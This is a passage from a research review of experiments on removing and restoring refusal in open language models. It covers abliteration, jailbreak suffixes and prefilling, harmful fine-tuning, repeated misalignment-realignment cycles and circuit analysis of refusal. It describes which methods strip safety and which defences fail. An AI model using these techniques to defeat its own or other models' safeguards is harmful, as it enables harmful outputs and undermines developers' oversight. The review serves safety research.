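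For the abliterated Llama model, AUROC was 0.89 before the safety training, 0.90 after training with one updated probe and 0.87 with 16. On three other sets of examples, it never fell below 0.93. A new probe could detect harmfulness even in the models that had evaded a frozen probe. The models therefore still distinguished harmful from harmless text, although what they wrote had changed.

The starting value of 0.89 is also direct evidence that an abliterated model still represents harm. However, the probe detects harm using the text of answers, not just the request. The group also gives no figure for the intact Llama model, so the deletion may still have weakened the signal. A probe can also rely on vocabulary. When a new probe scored a recipe the model had given in response to the bomb request, its highest readings were on the word "bomb".

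### Jailbreaks and preference training

The group put 40 new harmful requests to each model in three ways: asking plainly, adding a suffix optimised against that model, and prefilling the answer with a generic promise of a guide. The table gives StrongREJECT scores.

| Model | Plain requests | Optimised suffixes | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, original | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
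| Llama, abliterated | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Abliterated Llama, DPO on 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Abliterated Llama, DPO on 5,000 pairs | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Abliterated Llama, one updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Abliterated Llama, 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, DPO on 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, DPO on 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
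| Mistral, one updated probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The original Llama model and the probe-trained ones differed most under prefilling. The original was safe on plain requests but scored 0.59 when its answer was prefilled with a compliant opening, while the version trained with 16 probes scored 0.07. This fits Qi and colleagues' account of token depth, since the probe loss applies to every token of an answer. The test was easier than theirs, though, because it used a generic opening with nothing harmful in it rather than the first words of real harmful answers.

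The suffix results for Llama are less useful because the suffixes mainly made the abliterated model's answers worse. It scored 0.76 on plain requests and only 0.34 with a suffix. This also explains how the model trained with DPO on 750 pairs could have the lowest suffix score of any Llama model while still giving harmful answers to many plain requests. The group cautions that none of the attacks took the probe training into account, and that attacks designed to beat similar defences have worked before.

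The DPO results allow a rough comparison between the abliterated Llama and Mistral, which never had safety training. With 750 pairs, DPO reduced Mistral's score on plain requests from 0.73 to 0.15, but Llama's only from 0.76 to 0.52. If Llama's old safety training had given it a head start, we would expect it to improve faster than Mistral. The probe training shows no head start either, since Mristral ended with the lower score under both kinds of updated probe. The models differ in too many ways to calculate how the old safety training affected retraining speed, but neither result suggests that Llama was quicker to align.

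The training data may explain part of the weak DPO result. The preference pairs came from BeaverTails, which *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also used for DPO on an abliterated Llama 3 8B. After training on about 36,000 BeaverTails pairs, that model still gave harmful answers to 72.2% of requests, averaged over three test sets. The average was 22.2% after training on about 7,400 more strictly filtered pairs from other sources.

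### A second abliteration

The group next abliterated the probe-trained models, using the same program that had abliterated the Llama model. The table shows StrongREJECT scores on the 40 plain requests.

| Model | Before | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, original | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Llama, one updated probe | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Llama, 16 updated probes | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama, one retrained probe | 0.20 | 0.42 |
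| Llama, 16 retrained probes | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Mistral, one updated probe | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Mistral, one retrained probe | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Mistral, 16 retrained probes | 0.16 | 0.38 |

For the models trained with updated probes, the score changed by between −0.03 and +0.07. Changes this small may be noise, because the Llama model with one updated probe scored 0.22 on the same plain requests in the jailbreak tests and 0.35 here, before the second abliteration. The increases of 0.18 to 0.22 in three of the four retrained-probe models are less likely to be noise, because they all go in the same direction. The group does not explain why retrained probes would give less protection, even though the two kinds of training produced a similar mixture of answers.

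Even so, the probe-trained models differ greatly from the original Llama model. The original's safety consisted mostly of refusing, and deleting the refusal direction removed that. The probe-trained models avoid harm by other means, which deleting that direction doesn't necessarily affect. If the new training had only rebuilt the old refusal signal, a second abliteration should have removed it.

The attack was also poorly suited to these models. The program tries many versions of the edit and keeps the one that leaves the fewest refusals without changing the model too much. These models hardly ever refuse, so there is almost nothing to reduce, and counting refusals cannot identify which version would bring harmful answers back. A fairer test would score each edit by how harmful the answers are. The result shows that the new safety does not depend on refusal, but it does not show that the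 safety would survive an attack on whatever it does depend on.

Training on activations can also protect an intact model from abliteration. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tested Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that trains a model's activations away from harmful states, on Llama 3 8B Instruct. When they deleted the refusal direction, the Circuit Breakers model had a StrongREJECT score of 0.24, compared with 0.75 for the ordinary version. When they instead removed the neurons that a different attack had linked to safety, the scores were 0.79 and 0.84. The protection may therefore not extend to another edit of the weights.

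### Harmless fine-tuning

The new safety training withstood fine-tuning much less well than the original model's. The group fine-tuned four probe-trained Llama models and the original instruct model with LoRA on 400 conversations, repeating each run with three random seeds. When all the conversations were harmless, the original model's score barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12. The score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 for the model trained with 16 updated probes, and from 0.08 to 0.91 for the one trained with a single retrained probe. The other two probe-trained models also lost their safety. These scores are about as high as the abliterated model's before the new safety training, though the group used a newer version of the judge for this test.

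When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, every model became unsafe, with scores between 0.66 and 0.87. The model trained with 16 updated probes held up best, scoring 0.66 with one-fifth harmful conversations, compared with 0.86 for the original instruct model. Oddly, purely harmless data damaged its safety more than this mixture did, so ordinary conversation alone was enough to make it unsafe.

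The original model's score of 0.12 came from a mild test, so it doesn't show that standard safety training generally withstands harmless fine-tuning. The test used LoRA, which Guo and colleagues found does much less early damage to refusal than full fine-tuning. The harmless conversations also came from Magpie, a dataset that its developers generated by prompting aligned models. Such text may closely resemble what the original Llama model would write anyway, in which case training on it would change little.

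### Why the new safety is easy to override

The group suggests, but did not test, that further fine-tuning may override the small LoRA update that probe training added to the abliterated weights. Without that update, the model complies with harmful requests. This explanation is plausible because the probe training ran for at most 50 steps, while the fine-tuning ran for 75.

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *LoX* that the amount of safety data affects how well a model resists attacks after later fine-tuning. They trained the Llama-2-7B base model with DPO on different amounts of safety data and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. Attacks then succeeded 33% of the time against the model trained on 22,500 safety examples and 15% of the time against the one trained on 65,600.

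More examples might have taught the model something new as well as producing a larger update. Perin and colleagues therefore also enlarged the update without any further training. They took the difference between the safe model's weights and the base model's, found its few strongest patterns, and made these 2.25 times as large:

new weights = base weights + safety update + 1.25 × strongest patterns of the safety update

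Suppose the update has a strength of 1 along one of these patterns, and later fine-tuning reduces it by 0.8, leaving 0.2. After the enlargement, the strength is 2.25, and the same reduction leaves 1.45. In the experiment, enlarging the update lowered the attack success rate from 52% to 7% after harmless fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset, and from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Perin and colleagues also found that the enlarged update moved the model to a region where small changes to the weights affect safety less, so the benefit may not come from size alone. A simple test of the group's explanation would be to enlarge the probe-trained models' updates in the same way and repeat the harmless fine-tuning.

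The training objective could matter just as much. Harmless conversations teach a model to answer the question it was asked coherently and directly, which is the opposite of treating a question about bombs as one about cooking or breaking off into a list of numbers. This training conflicts less with refusal, because an ordinary instruct model already answers harmless questions directly and refuses only harmful ones. If this explanation is right, the probe-trained models would lose their safety even if the update that made them safe were larger, while a stripped model that had learned explicit refusals through a small update might keep them. The group's DPO-trained models may fit that description, but the group did not fine-tune them.

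The re-aligned model also differs from the original Llama model in its starting weights. If fine-tuning wipes out an update to abliterated weights, the model goes back to complying, whereas the original refusals may still be there if the same update was made to intact weights. The study didn't apply the probe training to an intact instruct model, so its comparison with the original Llama model changes the starting weights, the objective and the amount of safety training all at once. The re-aligned model is fragile, but the experiment can't show that the earlier abliteration is the cause.

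### The same training for stripped and intact models

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* comes closer to the missing comparison. It compares abliterated versions of three models with the original instruct models, training each with standard DPO and, separately, with a staged form of DPO that moves from easy examples to hard ones. The settings were the same for the abliterated and original models. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over three test sets.

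| Model | Stripped, no training | Stripped, DPO | Original, DPO | Stripped, staged | Original, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.2% | 22.2% | 2.5% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.7% | 38.1% | 1.8% | 13.3% | 1.6% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 73.9% | 10.3% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 1.1% |

The stripped models improved greatly but remained more harmful than the originals on every test set, partly because the originals began with nearly all of their safety in place. The paper does not give the originals' scores before the extra training, so it is unclear how much that training improved them. The originals' figures come from a single run, while those for the trained stripped models are averages of three runs.

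The abliterated models were trained for five passes over more than 7,000 preference pairs, and the Llama and Qwen models still gave harmful answers more than 13% of the time under the better method. For the fine-tuned models, by contrast, one to ten examples were often enough to cut attack success to zero or near zero. The studies used different training methods and tests, but the gap is large enough to suggest that abliteration and fine-tuning leave a model in different states. Fine-tuning may only weaken the link between recognizing harm and refusing, so that a little training restores it, while abliteration may block it.

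The researchers applied LoRA in a way that may have kept the models from regaining the refusal direction. They trained additions only to the parts of each attention component that select and read information, not to the parts that write its output. If the abliteration was exact, none of the parts that write output can produce the refusal direction, and this training cannot change that. The models would then have had to learn to refuse along other directions. But community developers made the abliterated versions, and their edits may not have been exact.

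The researchers did not abliterate or fine-tune any of these models afterwards, so the experiment compares how safe the two kinds of model became but not how hard it would be to remove that safety. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did attack their models after training, though they had switched off part of the model only temporarily. They identified the neurons in Gemma-2-2B on which safety most depends, trained the model with DPO on 1,000 preference pairs under several conditions, and switched the neurons back on at the end. They then attacked the finished model by searching for safety neurons and removing them. The table gives the StrongREJECT score after this attack.

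| Training condition | Score after attack |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.71 |
| All neurons active | 0.52 |
| Random neurons switched off gradually | 0.50 |
| All safety neurons switched off from the start | 0.38 |
| Safety neurons switched off gradually | 0.23 |

All four trained versions used the same training data. Layered safety, the version with every neuron active, and the control with random neurons gave about equal protection, and less than the other two. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko attribute this to the fact that a model whose safety is mostly intact already refuses, so the training has little to correct. With the safety neurons off, the model has to learn to refuse through other parts. Switching them all off at once worked less well than doing it gradually, perhaps because it also damaged the model's general ability and left less safety to build on.

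In this case, safety training on a partly stripped model produced a sturdier model than the same training on an intact one. The finished model has its original safety neurons as well as whatever it learned without them, so it is not a re-aligned stripped model in the usual sense. The comparison covers only one small model and excludes fine-tuning attacks, the kind that undid the probe-trained models.

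## Repeated rounds of misalignment and realignment

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that wrote *Safety at One Shot*, removed a model's safety by fine-tuning it on harmful answers, which they call misalignment, and then realigned it. They repeated this cycle five times. One removal and one repair are too few to test whether safety training works like a switch. If it did, a model could lose and regain its refusals any number of times, returning to the same state each time.

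### Four models and six training methods

The group started with instruct versions of Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Gemma 2 and Mistral, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, and removed safety from each model with six methods. Four of them, LoRA and the related methods QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3, train the model to imitate example answers and leave its original weights frozen. The other two, DPO and ORPO, are preference methods. The group then used the same six methods to re-align the Llama and Gemma models, with either 950 pairs from the public preference dataset safe-rlhf or 500 from another, hh-rlhf.

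The test set had 1,900 harmful questions from four public benchmarks in ten categories, the largest being hate speech (484 questions) and the smallest financial advice (56). The group removed questions that closely resembled the training data. Three language models judged each answer. The main text describes a majority vote, but according to an appendix, an answer counted as unsafe only if "more than two" judges rated it unsafe, which would require all three. The combined verdict matched human labels on 84% of 200 answers. Those answers came from original and misaligned models, so the check doesn't show how well the judges rate answers from re-aligned models.

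### Removal with ORPO and repair with DPO

ORPO removed safety most effectively. It raised the average share of unsafe answers across the four models from 29% to 75%, compared with 71% for full fine-tuning, 59% for LoRA and 42% for DPO. Its lead comes entirely from Gemma 2, on which the other methods were much less effective. On the remaining three models, LoRA averaged 76% unsafe answers and ORPO 74%.

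DPO produced the largest repairs. Zhang and colleagues report each repair as a change in the share of unsafe answers. The approximate shares below, for the safe-rlhf pairs, are the starting shares plus those changes. Before any training, the share was 35% for Llama and 2% for Gemma.

| Safety removed with | Llama, stripped | Llama, repaired with ORPO | Llama, repaired with DPO | Gemma, stripped | Gemma, repaired with ORPO | Gemma, repaired with DPO |
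|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 74% | 42% | 74% | 9% | 42% | 6% |
| QLoRA | 68% | 40% | 70% | 11% | 43% | 8% |
| AdaLoRA | 76% | 41% | 0% | 2% | 41% | 0% |
| IA3 | 52% | 37% | 0% | 2% | 42% | 0% |
| DPO | 41% | 39% | 4% | 23% | 42% | 26% |
| ORPO | 76% | 38% | 0% | 80% | 44% | 41% |

In four of the six Llama cases, DPO cut unsafe answers to between 0% and 4%, far below the original model's 35%, so it did not return the model to its earlier state. DPO also had no useful effect on the Llama models whose safety training had been removed with LoRA or QLoRA, and the paper does not explain why.

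The repairs also made Llama less capable. DPO lowered the ORPO-stripped model's average score on four general benchmarks by 8.7 points, from 77.1. The LoRA-stripped model lost 11.9 points without becoming any safer. Most of Gemma's scores changed by about two points or less under DPO.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the methods' loss functions. ORPO adds two losses, one for imitating the preferred answer and one for making it more likely relative to the rejected answer. DPO has only a relative loss, which a model can reduce without learning to give the preferred answer. For example, if the preferred answer's probability falls from 2% to 1% while the rejected answer's falls from 50% to 1%, the DPO loss goes down even though the preferred answer has become less likely. When the rejected answer is a refusal, DPO can therefore suppress refusing without teaching the model to comply.

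In the public datasets used for realignment, each preferred answer only has to be more benign than the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues argue that ORPO overfits to the surface patterns of the preferred answers, while DPO learns the preference for safety that the answer pairs share.

Their internal evidence comes from the logit lens, which shows the most likely next words at each layer. On one violent question, the original Gemma 2 produced words of apology from layers 27 to 42, and the LoRA-trained version did much the same. The DPO version shifted to hesitant words such as "not" and "sure". The ORPO version produced words for means of violence from layer 30 on, which the group describes as a complete overwriting of the safety guardrails.

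That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The lens displays only the leading words at each layer, so a weaker refusal signal could persist without appearing among them, as Guo and colleagues found in Llama models after harmless fine-tuning. The group also did not copy or delete activations to test whether the old mechanism still worked.

### Why re-alignment made Gemma 2 less safe

Gemma 2 became less safe under several of the repairs. The clearest case is the version trained with IA3, which gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of the questions, compared with 2.2% for the original. Re-aligning it in effect added safety training to a model that was still safe. Repairing it with ORPO raised the share of unsafe answers to about 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that re-alignment can inadvertently weaken a model with strong safeguards.

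The reason may be that ORPO training on safe-rlhf pulled each model towards a level set by the training data. In the table, every Gemma model ended between 41% and 44%, whether it had started at 2% or 80%, and every Llama model ended between 37% and 42%. If many of the preferred answers were only less harmful than the alternative, imitating them would improve a badly stripped model and damage a safe one. This would also explain why LoRA repair made the DPO-stripped Llama model slightly worse, from 41% to about 46%, a result the group leaves for further investigation.

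The pattern is less consistent with the hh-rlhf pairs, where the same calculation puts the Llama models between 61% and 79% after ORPO. Even so, it is a reason not to treat a model's safety after repair as a measure of how much of its original safety survived. *Safety at One Shot* restored Llama 3.1's safety almost completely with a single explicit refusal, while 950 preference pairs left the model giving unsafe answers to about two in five questions. The answers in the repair data may matter more here than the depth of the original training.

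### Five rounds on Llama 3.1

In the repeated rounds, Zhang and colleagues used ORPO both to remove Llama 3.1's safety training and to restore it. They used the same harmful dataset for every removal and, in the main version, the safe-rlhf dataset for every repair. In a single cycle with these methods and data, unsafe answers rose from 35% to 76% after removal and fell to about 38% after repair. The average ability score rose from 76.4 to 77.1, then fell to 71.2.

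Over the five rounds, each removal tended to produce fewer unsafe answers than the one before, and each re-alignment tended to leave more, so the rates of unsafe answers in the stripped and re-aligned states moved closer together. Ability declined modestly. By contrast, in the abliterated Llama model that the ETH Zurich and Tübingen group re-aligned, the first attempt at fine-tuning removed most of the new safety.

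The outcome was worse with hh-rlhf. The first repair reduced unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%, and the rate later settled at about 77%, where neither misalignment nor realignment training changed it much. This left the model in the state an attacker would want, although Zhang and colleagues say that repeated rounds make things harder for both attackers and defenders.

In a third version, the group also used the harmful dataset for the repairs, swapping the preferred and rejected answers. This gave the strongest repairs of the three versions, but training on the same pairs in reverse did not undo the earlier training. The removals still weakened from round to round, the repairs still left more unsafe answers, and both eventually levelled off.

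### Residue, damage and saturation

A switch that simply turned refusal on and off would not drift like this, so each round must leave something behind. In the weights, this is unsurprising. Each round trains a small addition, merges it into the model and freezes it, so that after two rounds

weights = original + removal 1 + repair 1 + removal 2 + repair 2

Each repair runs for a fixed number of passes over its own data and need not exactly reverse the removal. If a removal shifts two weights by (3, 0) and the repair shifts them by (−2, 1), the model may refuse again, but its weights are (1, 1) away from where they began. The drift in behaviour is more informative than the drift in weights, because it shows that these leftover changes eventually affect how the model responds to further training.

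The leftover effects may have little to do with safety, since five rounds of training could have damaged the model. Damage could make its harmful answers less usable and its refusals less reliable, which would make the misaligned and realigned states more similar. The falling ability scores fit this explanation, but the decline is modest, and the benchmarks would not show whether the damage was concentrated in the behaviours under test.

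Saturation is another possibility. In the third version, the model saw the same 390 questions with the same two answers in every round. Once it has learned both answers well, the imitation part of the ORPO loss produces only small updates in either direction, so each round changes the model less. The same might happen with any pair of opposed habits. Alternating between two writing styles for five rounds would test that, and using new questions in each round would reduce the effect of memorised answers.

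The evidence also comes from one model and one training method, with no repeated runs reported. It shows that the cycle is not reversible under these conditions, but it can't show whether the original safety training was deep.

### Faster re-alignment after longer safety training

A model that recovers less completely may still recover faster. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) measured recovery speed in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, using a design close to the one needed to measure relearning savings. They gave base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B basic instruction training, then trained copies on safe answers for different lengths of time, and afterwards on harmful answers. From the harmful-answer stage, they chose versions whose safety was closest to the starting level and trained those on safe answers again.

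Models with longer initial safety training relearned safety faster, although all the models looked about equally unsafe when re-alignment began. Huang and colleagues also report that re-alignment was substantially faster than the first alignment. The comparison between models is better evidence of a surviving trace than the quick repairs of ready-made instruct models, because it holds the starting level of safety fixed and varies only the earlier training. Similarly, models that had been misaligned on narrow data and then repaired became misaligned again within a few steps.

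Their theory offers an explanation. In its simplest form, the pull of the training data on a model's safety is

pull = sum over tokens v of (safe(v) − harmful(v)) × data(v)

Here safe(v) is the probability of token v among the model's safe answers, harmful(v) is its probability among the harmful ones, and data(v) is its share in the training data. Suppose every training answer opens with "I" and two stripped models never open a harmful answer that way. Both models give safe answers 10% of the time. In the model with earlier safety training, 90% of those safe answers open with "I", compared with 20% in the other. The pull is 0.9 for the first model and 0.2 for the second, even though they give safe answers equally often, because more of the first model's safe answers already resemble what the training will reward.

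The theory also includes an opposing force, which is stronger when a model's safe answers are all alike. Huang and colleagues tested this with four safety datasets, ranging from one fixed refusal template to answers in varied styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on more uniform data lost their safety faster, even when the later fine-tuning used harmless instructions. This fits Labunets's finding that uniform refusal openings make refusal easier to remove. Huang and colleagues did not, however, measure the two forces directly.

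The surviving effect of safety training may be specific to the training data, since the relearning stage used the same source of safe answers as the first. The effect is also not unique to safety, because models trained to write positive or negative film reviews showed the same acceleration. The experiment covers only one cycle of supervised fine-tuning, so it is compatible with the drift over five rounds. Earlier training could help a model move quickly towards refusal while accumulated changes lower the level it finally reaches.

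### Reapplying safety training to image generators

In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) ran a small experiment on how far an image generator returns to its earlier safe behavior when developers repeat the original safety procedure. They studied methods that stop Stable Diffusion from producing content such as nudity or violence. They fine-tuned all the weights of the image-producing network on about 5,000 harmless captioned photographs, a step that can bring such content back, and then reapplied three of the methods.

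| Method | Robustness score after harmless fine-tuning | Safety after reapplication, as a share of the original level |
|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 86% |
| ESD | 0.684 | 81% |
| FMN | 0.149 | 60% |

None of the three returned to its original level, but the more robust methods came closer. Alam and colleagues suggest that safety is also easier to restore when a method builds it more deeply into the model's structure.

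The percentages compare safety after repair with its original level, so they don't show how much of the lost safety came back. If safety fell from 90% to 70% and the repair raised it to 77.4%, the model would be at 86% of its original level but would have regained only 37% of the loss. A method that had lost little safety could therefore rank first even if reapplying it restored almost none of it.

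The robustness scores raise a further problem. The paper defines them as

robustness = 1 / (1 + e^(change in harmfulness))

so a model whose harmfulness did not change would score 0.5. By this formula, fine-tuning made the RECE and ESD models safer, which is hard to reconcile with a repair that left them below their original level. Alam and colleagues call the recovery result preliminary. With three methods and no figures for safety just before the repair, it can't establish that robust safety is easier to restore.

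## Whether restored refusal uses the original mechanism

Models with longer safety training relearn it faster after a removal, so something from that training probably survives. The original refusal mechanism may remain and only need reconnecting, or other remnants of the training may help the model learn a new mechanism quickly. Refusal rates can't distinguish the two, because the restored model refuses in both cases. Researchers have to compare the internals of the original and restored models, or disable the old mechanism in the restored model and test whether it still refuses.

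### Four ways for a mechanism to differ

Two models that refuse the same requests may still differ in several respects, and each calls for its own test.

| What might differ | Test | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Measure the cosine similarity between the two models' refusal directions | Refusal may depend on more than one direction |
| Layers | Copy activations from one model into the other, one layer at a time, and see where refusal changes | A copy made close to the output transfers the answer itself |
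| Circuit | Find a small set of components that produces refusals in each model, and count the shared ones | Two searches of the same model can find different sets |
| Causal dependence | Delete the original direction or components from the restored model and see whether it still refuses | Other components may take over |

The most direct test is whether restored refusal causally depends on the original mechanism. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) ran such a test, although its model had lost its refusals within a conversation and not through training. A correction to the model's activations restored refusal in 11 of 13 selected cases, but in only 1 of the 13 when the component along the refusal direction was removed. In a harder version, where the correction never worked, adding a push along the refusal direction restored refusal in 11 cases, while an equally large push in a random direction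 restored it in 1. These results show that the restored refusals depended on the usual refusal direction.

### Recognising harm after refusal has gone

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, by Jungseob Lee and colleagues, is the most detailed study of what harmful fine-tuning leaves behind. It covers six instruct models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters each. The models refused at least 91% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and at most 6% afterward.

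Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on each intact model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the same model after safety removal. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run. In 67 of them, it beat a classifier based only on which words a request contained.

Base models recognise harmful requests almost as well as their instruct versions. On the same requests, new probes scored 0.907 to 0.944 on three base models and 0.946 to 0.976 on their instruct versions, while the word-based classifier scored about 0.84. Safety training and the rest of instruction training together added at most 0.043. A stripped model that can still recognise harm may therefore have gained nearly all of that ability in pretraining, so the ability is weak evidence that its safety training survived.

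In the stripped models, the probe still tended to score harmful requests above harmless ones, but fine-tuning had often shifted the scores as a whole. With its original cut-off, the probe was at most 60% accurate in 49 of the 72 cases, where guessing would give 50%. Resetting the cut-off using only harmless requests raised average accuracy on new requests from 60.2% to 71.3% in the Llama model. If a model's later layers also rely on something like a fixed cut-off, this kind of shift could turn refusal off without erasing any knowledge of harm. The study doesn't test whether shifting the scores back would restore refusal.

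### Restoring refusal with the original activations

Lee and colleagues next ran the intact and stripped models on the same text and replaced the stripped model's activations at one layer with the intact model's, at every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, patching layer 12 restored refusal to at most 5%, while patching layer 15 restored it to 77% to 91%. The other models had similarly sharp transitions. When the fine-tuning used 100 harmful examples, the average transition was 47% to 81% of the way through the network, depending on the model. It was generally shallower with fewer examples.

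The layers above the patch had also been through the harmful fine-tuning, yet they still turned the original activations into refusals, so that part of the old mechanism must have remained usable. This is stronger evidence than Guo and colleagues' final-layer patch provides, because about half of the stripped model's layers still had to process the patched activations.

Copied activations might also disrupt a harmful answer so badly that the model defaults to refusing. To test this, the researchers copied the intact model's activations from a different prompt.

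| Source of the copied activations | Refusals, layer 18 | Refusals, layer 23 | Refusals, layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same request | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
| Another harmful request | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
| A harmless request | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

Activations from a harmless request almost never produced refusals, so disruption alone doesn't cause them. The middle row suggests that the activations at layers 18 and 23 are still partly specific to the request. By layer 27, they seem to encode refusal in a general form that works for any harmful request.

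### When the point of recovery moves

Freezing the layers up to the transition did not preserve refusal, even though those layers may be where refusal fails. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of the Llama model, so that harmful fine-tuning could change only the 14 layers above. With 100 harmful examples, the model still lost its refusals, as did the other five models when frozen up to their own transition depths. None of them refused more than 4% of requests.

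In the frozen Llama model, the original activations no longer restored refusal at layers 18, 21 or 24, but only from layer 27 or 28 onward. The transition stayed at layer 15 when the researchers froze only layers 0 to 5, and moved to layer 29 or 30 when they froze everything up to layer 23. Patching in the other direction gave consistent results. Copying activations at layer 28 from the frozen, stripped model into the intact one ended its refusals, whereas activations from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left it refusing 78% to 85% of requests.

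Llama can therefore lose refusal in at least two ways. In the ordinary stripped model, the lower layers no longer supply the activations that lead to refusal, although the upper layers would still respond to them. In the frozen model, the lower layers supply exactly the original activations, but the upper layers override them. The transition moved much less in the other models, to between two and nine layers above the frozen layers. Only Llama went through the full series of freezes.

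A restored model might therefore differ from the original at particular layers because of how it lost its refusals, even if the repair created no new refusal mechanism. The difference would also depend on how much harmful training the model received. When Llama was trained on only five or ten harmful examples, freezing did preserve most of its refusals.

Freezing also changed the form of the models' safe answers. Across the six models, the share of answers that the safety judge accepted but that contained no recognisable refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. When asked for a program to steal company data, the frozen Llama model only repeated the request and called it "highly illegal and unethical". A comparison that counted only refusals would miss this remaining safe behaviour.

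### One missing direction or several

Adding the refusal direction back to the activations did not properly repair the models, which suggests that harmful fine-tuning had done more than suppress that direction. In Llama, the best of many attempts raised refusals of harmful requests to only 37%, compared with 92% originally. One attempt on Qwen2.5-14B reached 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests.

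Lee and colleagues also split the full difference between the original and stripped models' activations at one layer into its strongest single direction and everything else. The table shows how many harmful requests the stripped models refused when each part was added back.

| Model and layer | Whole difference | Strongest direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 22 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
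| Yi-1.5-9B, layer 40 | 85% | 17% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 93% | 0% | 10% |

In OLMo-2-13B, the missing signal amounted to a single direction. In one Llama model and in Yi, neither the strongest direction nor the rest of the signal did much alone, so refusal needed both. In another Llama model, which had been fine-tuned more extensively, the signal without its strongest direction restored refusals to 68% at layer 26. Comparing one direction before and after a repair could therefore capture the whole mechanism in one model family and miss most of it in another.

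The damage was more compact in the weights. Removing the two strongest patterns from the weight change caused by fine-tuning brought refusals back to between 76% and 100% in four models, while removing two random patterns never raised them above 26%. Abro and Tahir's repair, which keeps the strongest patterns, would probably leave this kind of damage in place. The two-pattern repair was less effective after longer fine-tuning and failed against fine-tuning designed to defeat it. Where it worked, the original mechanism presumably returned because the repair moved the weights back towards their original values, without the models relearning anything.

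### Several refusal circuits in one model

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for refusal circuits made of neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They wanted a small set of neurons such that the model would still refuse if all the other neurons in those blocks were switched off, but would comply if that set was switched off. They found such a circuit in the Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B base models and in Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, each with less than 1% of the neurons.

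The Llama base model already refused 55.4% of the HarmBench requests. Switching off its circuit reduced refusals to zero and raised attack success from 48.4% to 91.2%, while switching off the same number of random neurons left attack success at 49.1%. The Qwen circuit was less distinctive, since switching it off raised attack success from 32.7% to 88.7%, but switching off random neurons also raised it, to 64.2%. On their own, all three circuits refused every request in another harmful test set. That set included no harmless requests, so a circuit that refused everything would have scored just as well.

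Yu and colleagues then trained the Llama base model to refuse and searched for circuits at successive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model during training. They compared circuits by the overlap

overlap = neurons in both circuits / neurons in either circuit

Overlap is the number of neurons two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so two circuits of 100 neurons that share 41 have an overlap of 41 / 159, or 0.26. Each search started from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the base model's circuit had an overlap of about 0.60 with the circuits found several steps into training. So the circuit changed gradually while the model learned to refuse.

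However, independent searches of a single checkpoint selected sets of neurons with an average overlap of only 0.26. This is far above the overlap of about 0.004 expected from two random selections of 0.74% of the neurons, but it is low enough to mean that one model contains several working refusal circuits that are mostly distinct.

An overlap of 0.26 between circuits from an original model and a restored one would not show that most of the mechanism was new, because two searches of the original model could give the same figure. The overlap of 0.60 between the base and trained models is no better as a standard, because searches that start from an earlier circuit tend to keep parts of it. A fair test would search each model independently several times and check whether circuits from different models overlap less than circuits from the same model.

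Work on other behaviours also suggests that a baseline is needed. In GPT-2 small, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found almost no overlap between the circuits that match a verb to its subject in two kinds of sentence. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, for one class of models, completely separate circuits can perform the same task. Overlap also poorly predicts whether two circuits are interchangeable. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that each worked on the other's version of a task and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did.

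Removing a circuit doesn't settle whether restored refusal uses the original mechanism either. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) compared two search methods on one model. On their own, the two resulting circuits differed by 39 percentage points in how often they refused, yet removing either one from the model cut refusals to about 3% or 6%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that removal can also make an important component look unnecessary, because backup attention heads can contribute more when the main ones are removed. It also cites earlier work in which individual components changed during pretraining while the overall method of solving a task stayed the same. By that standard, a restored model could use different neurons and still have the original mechanism.

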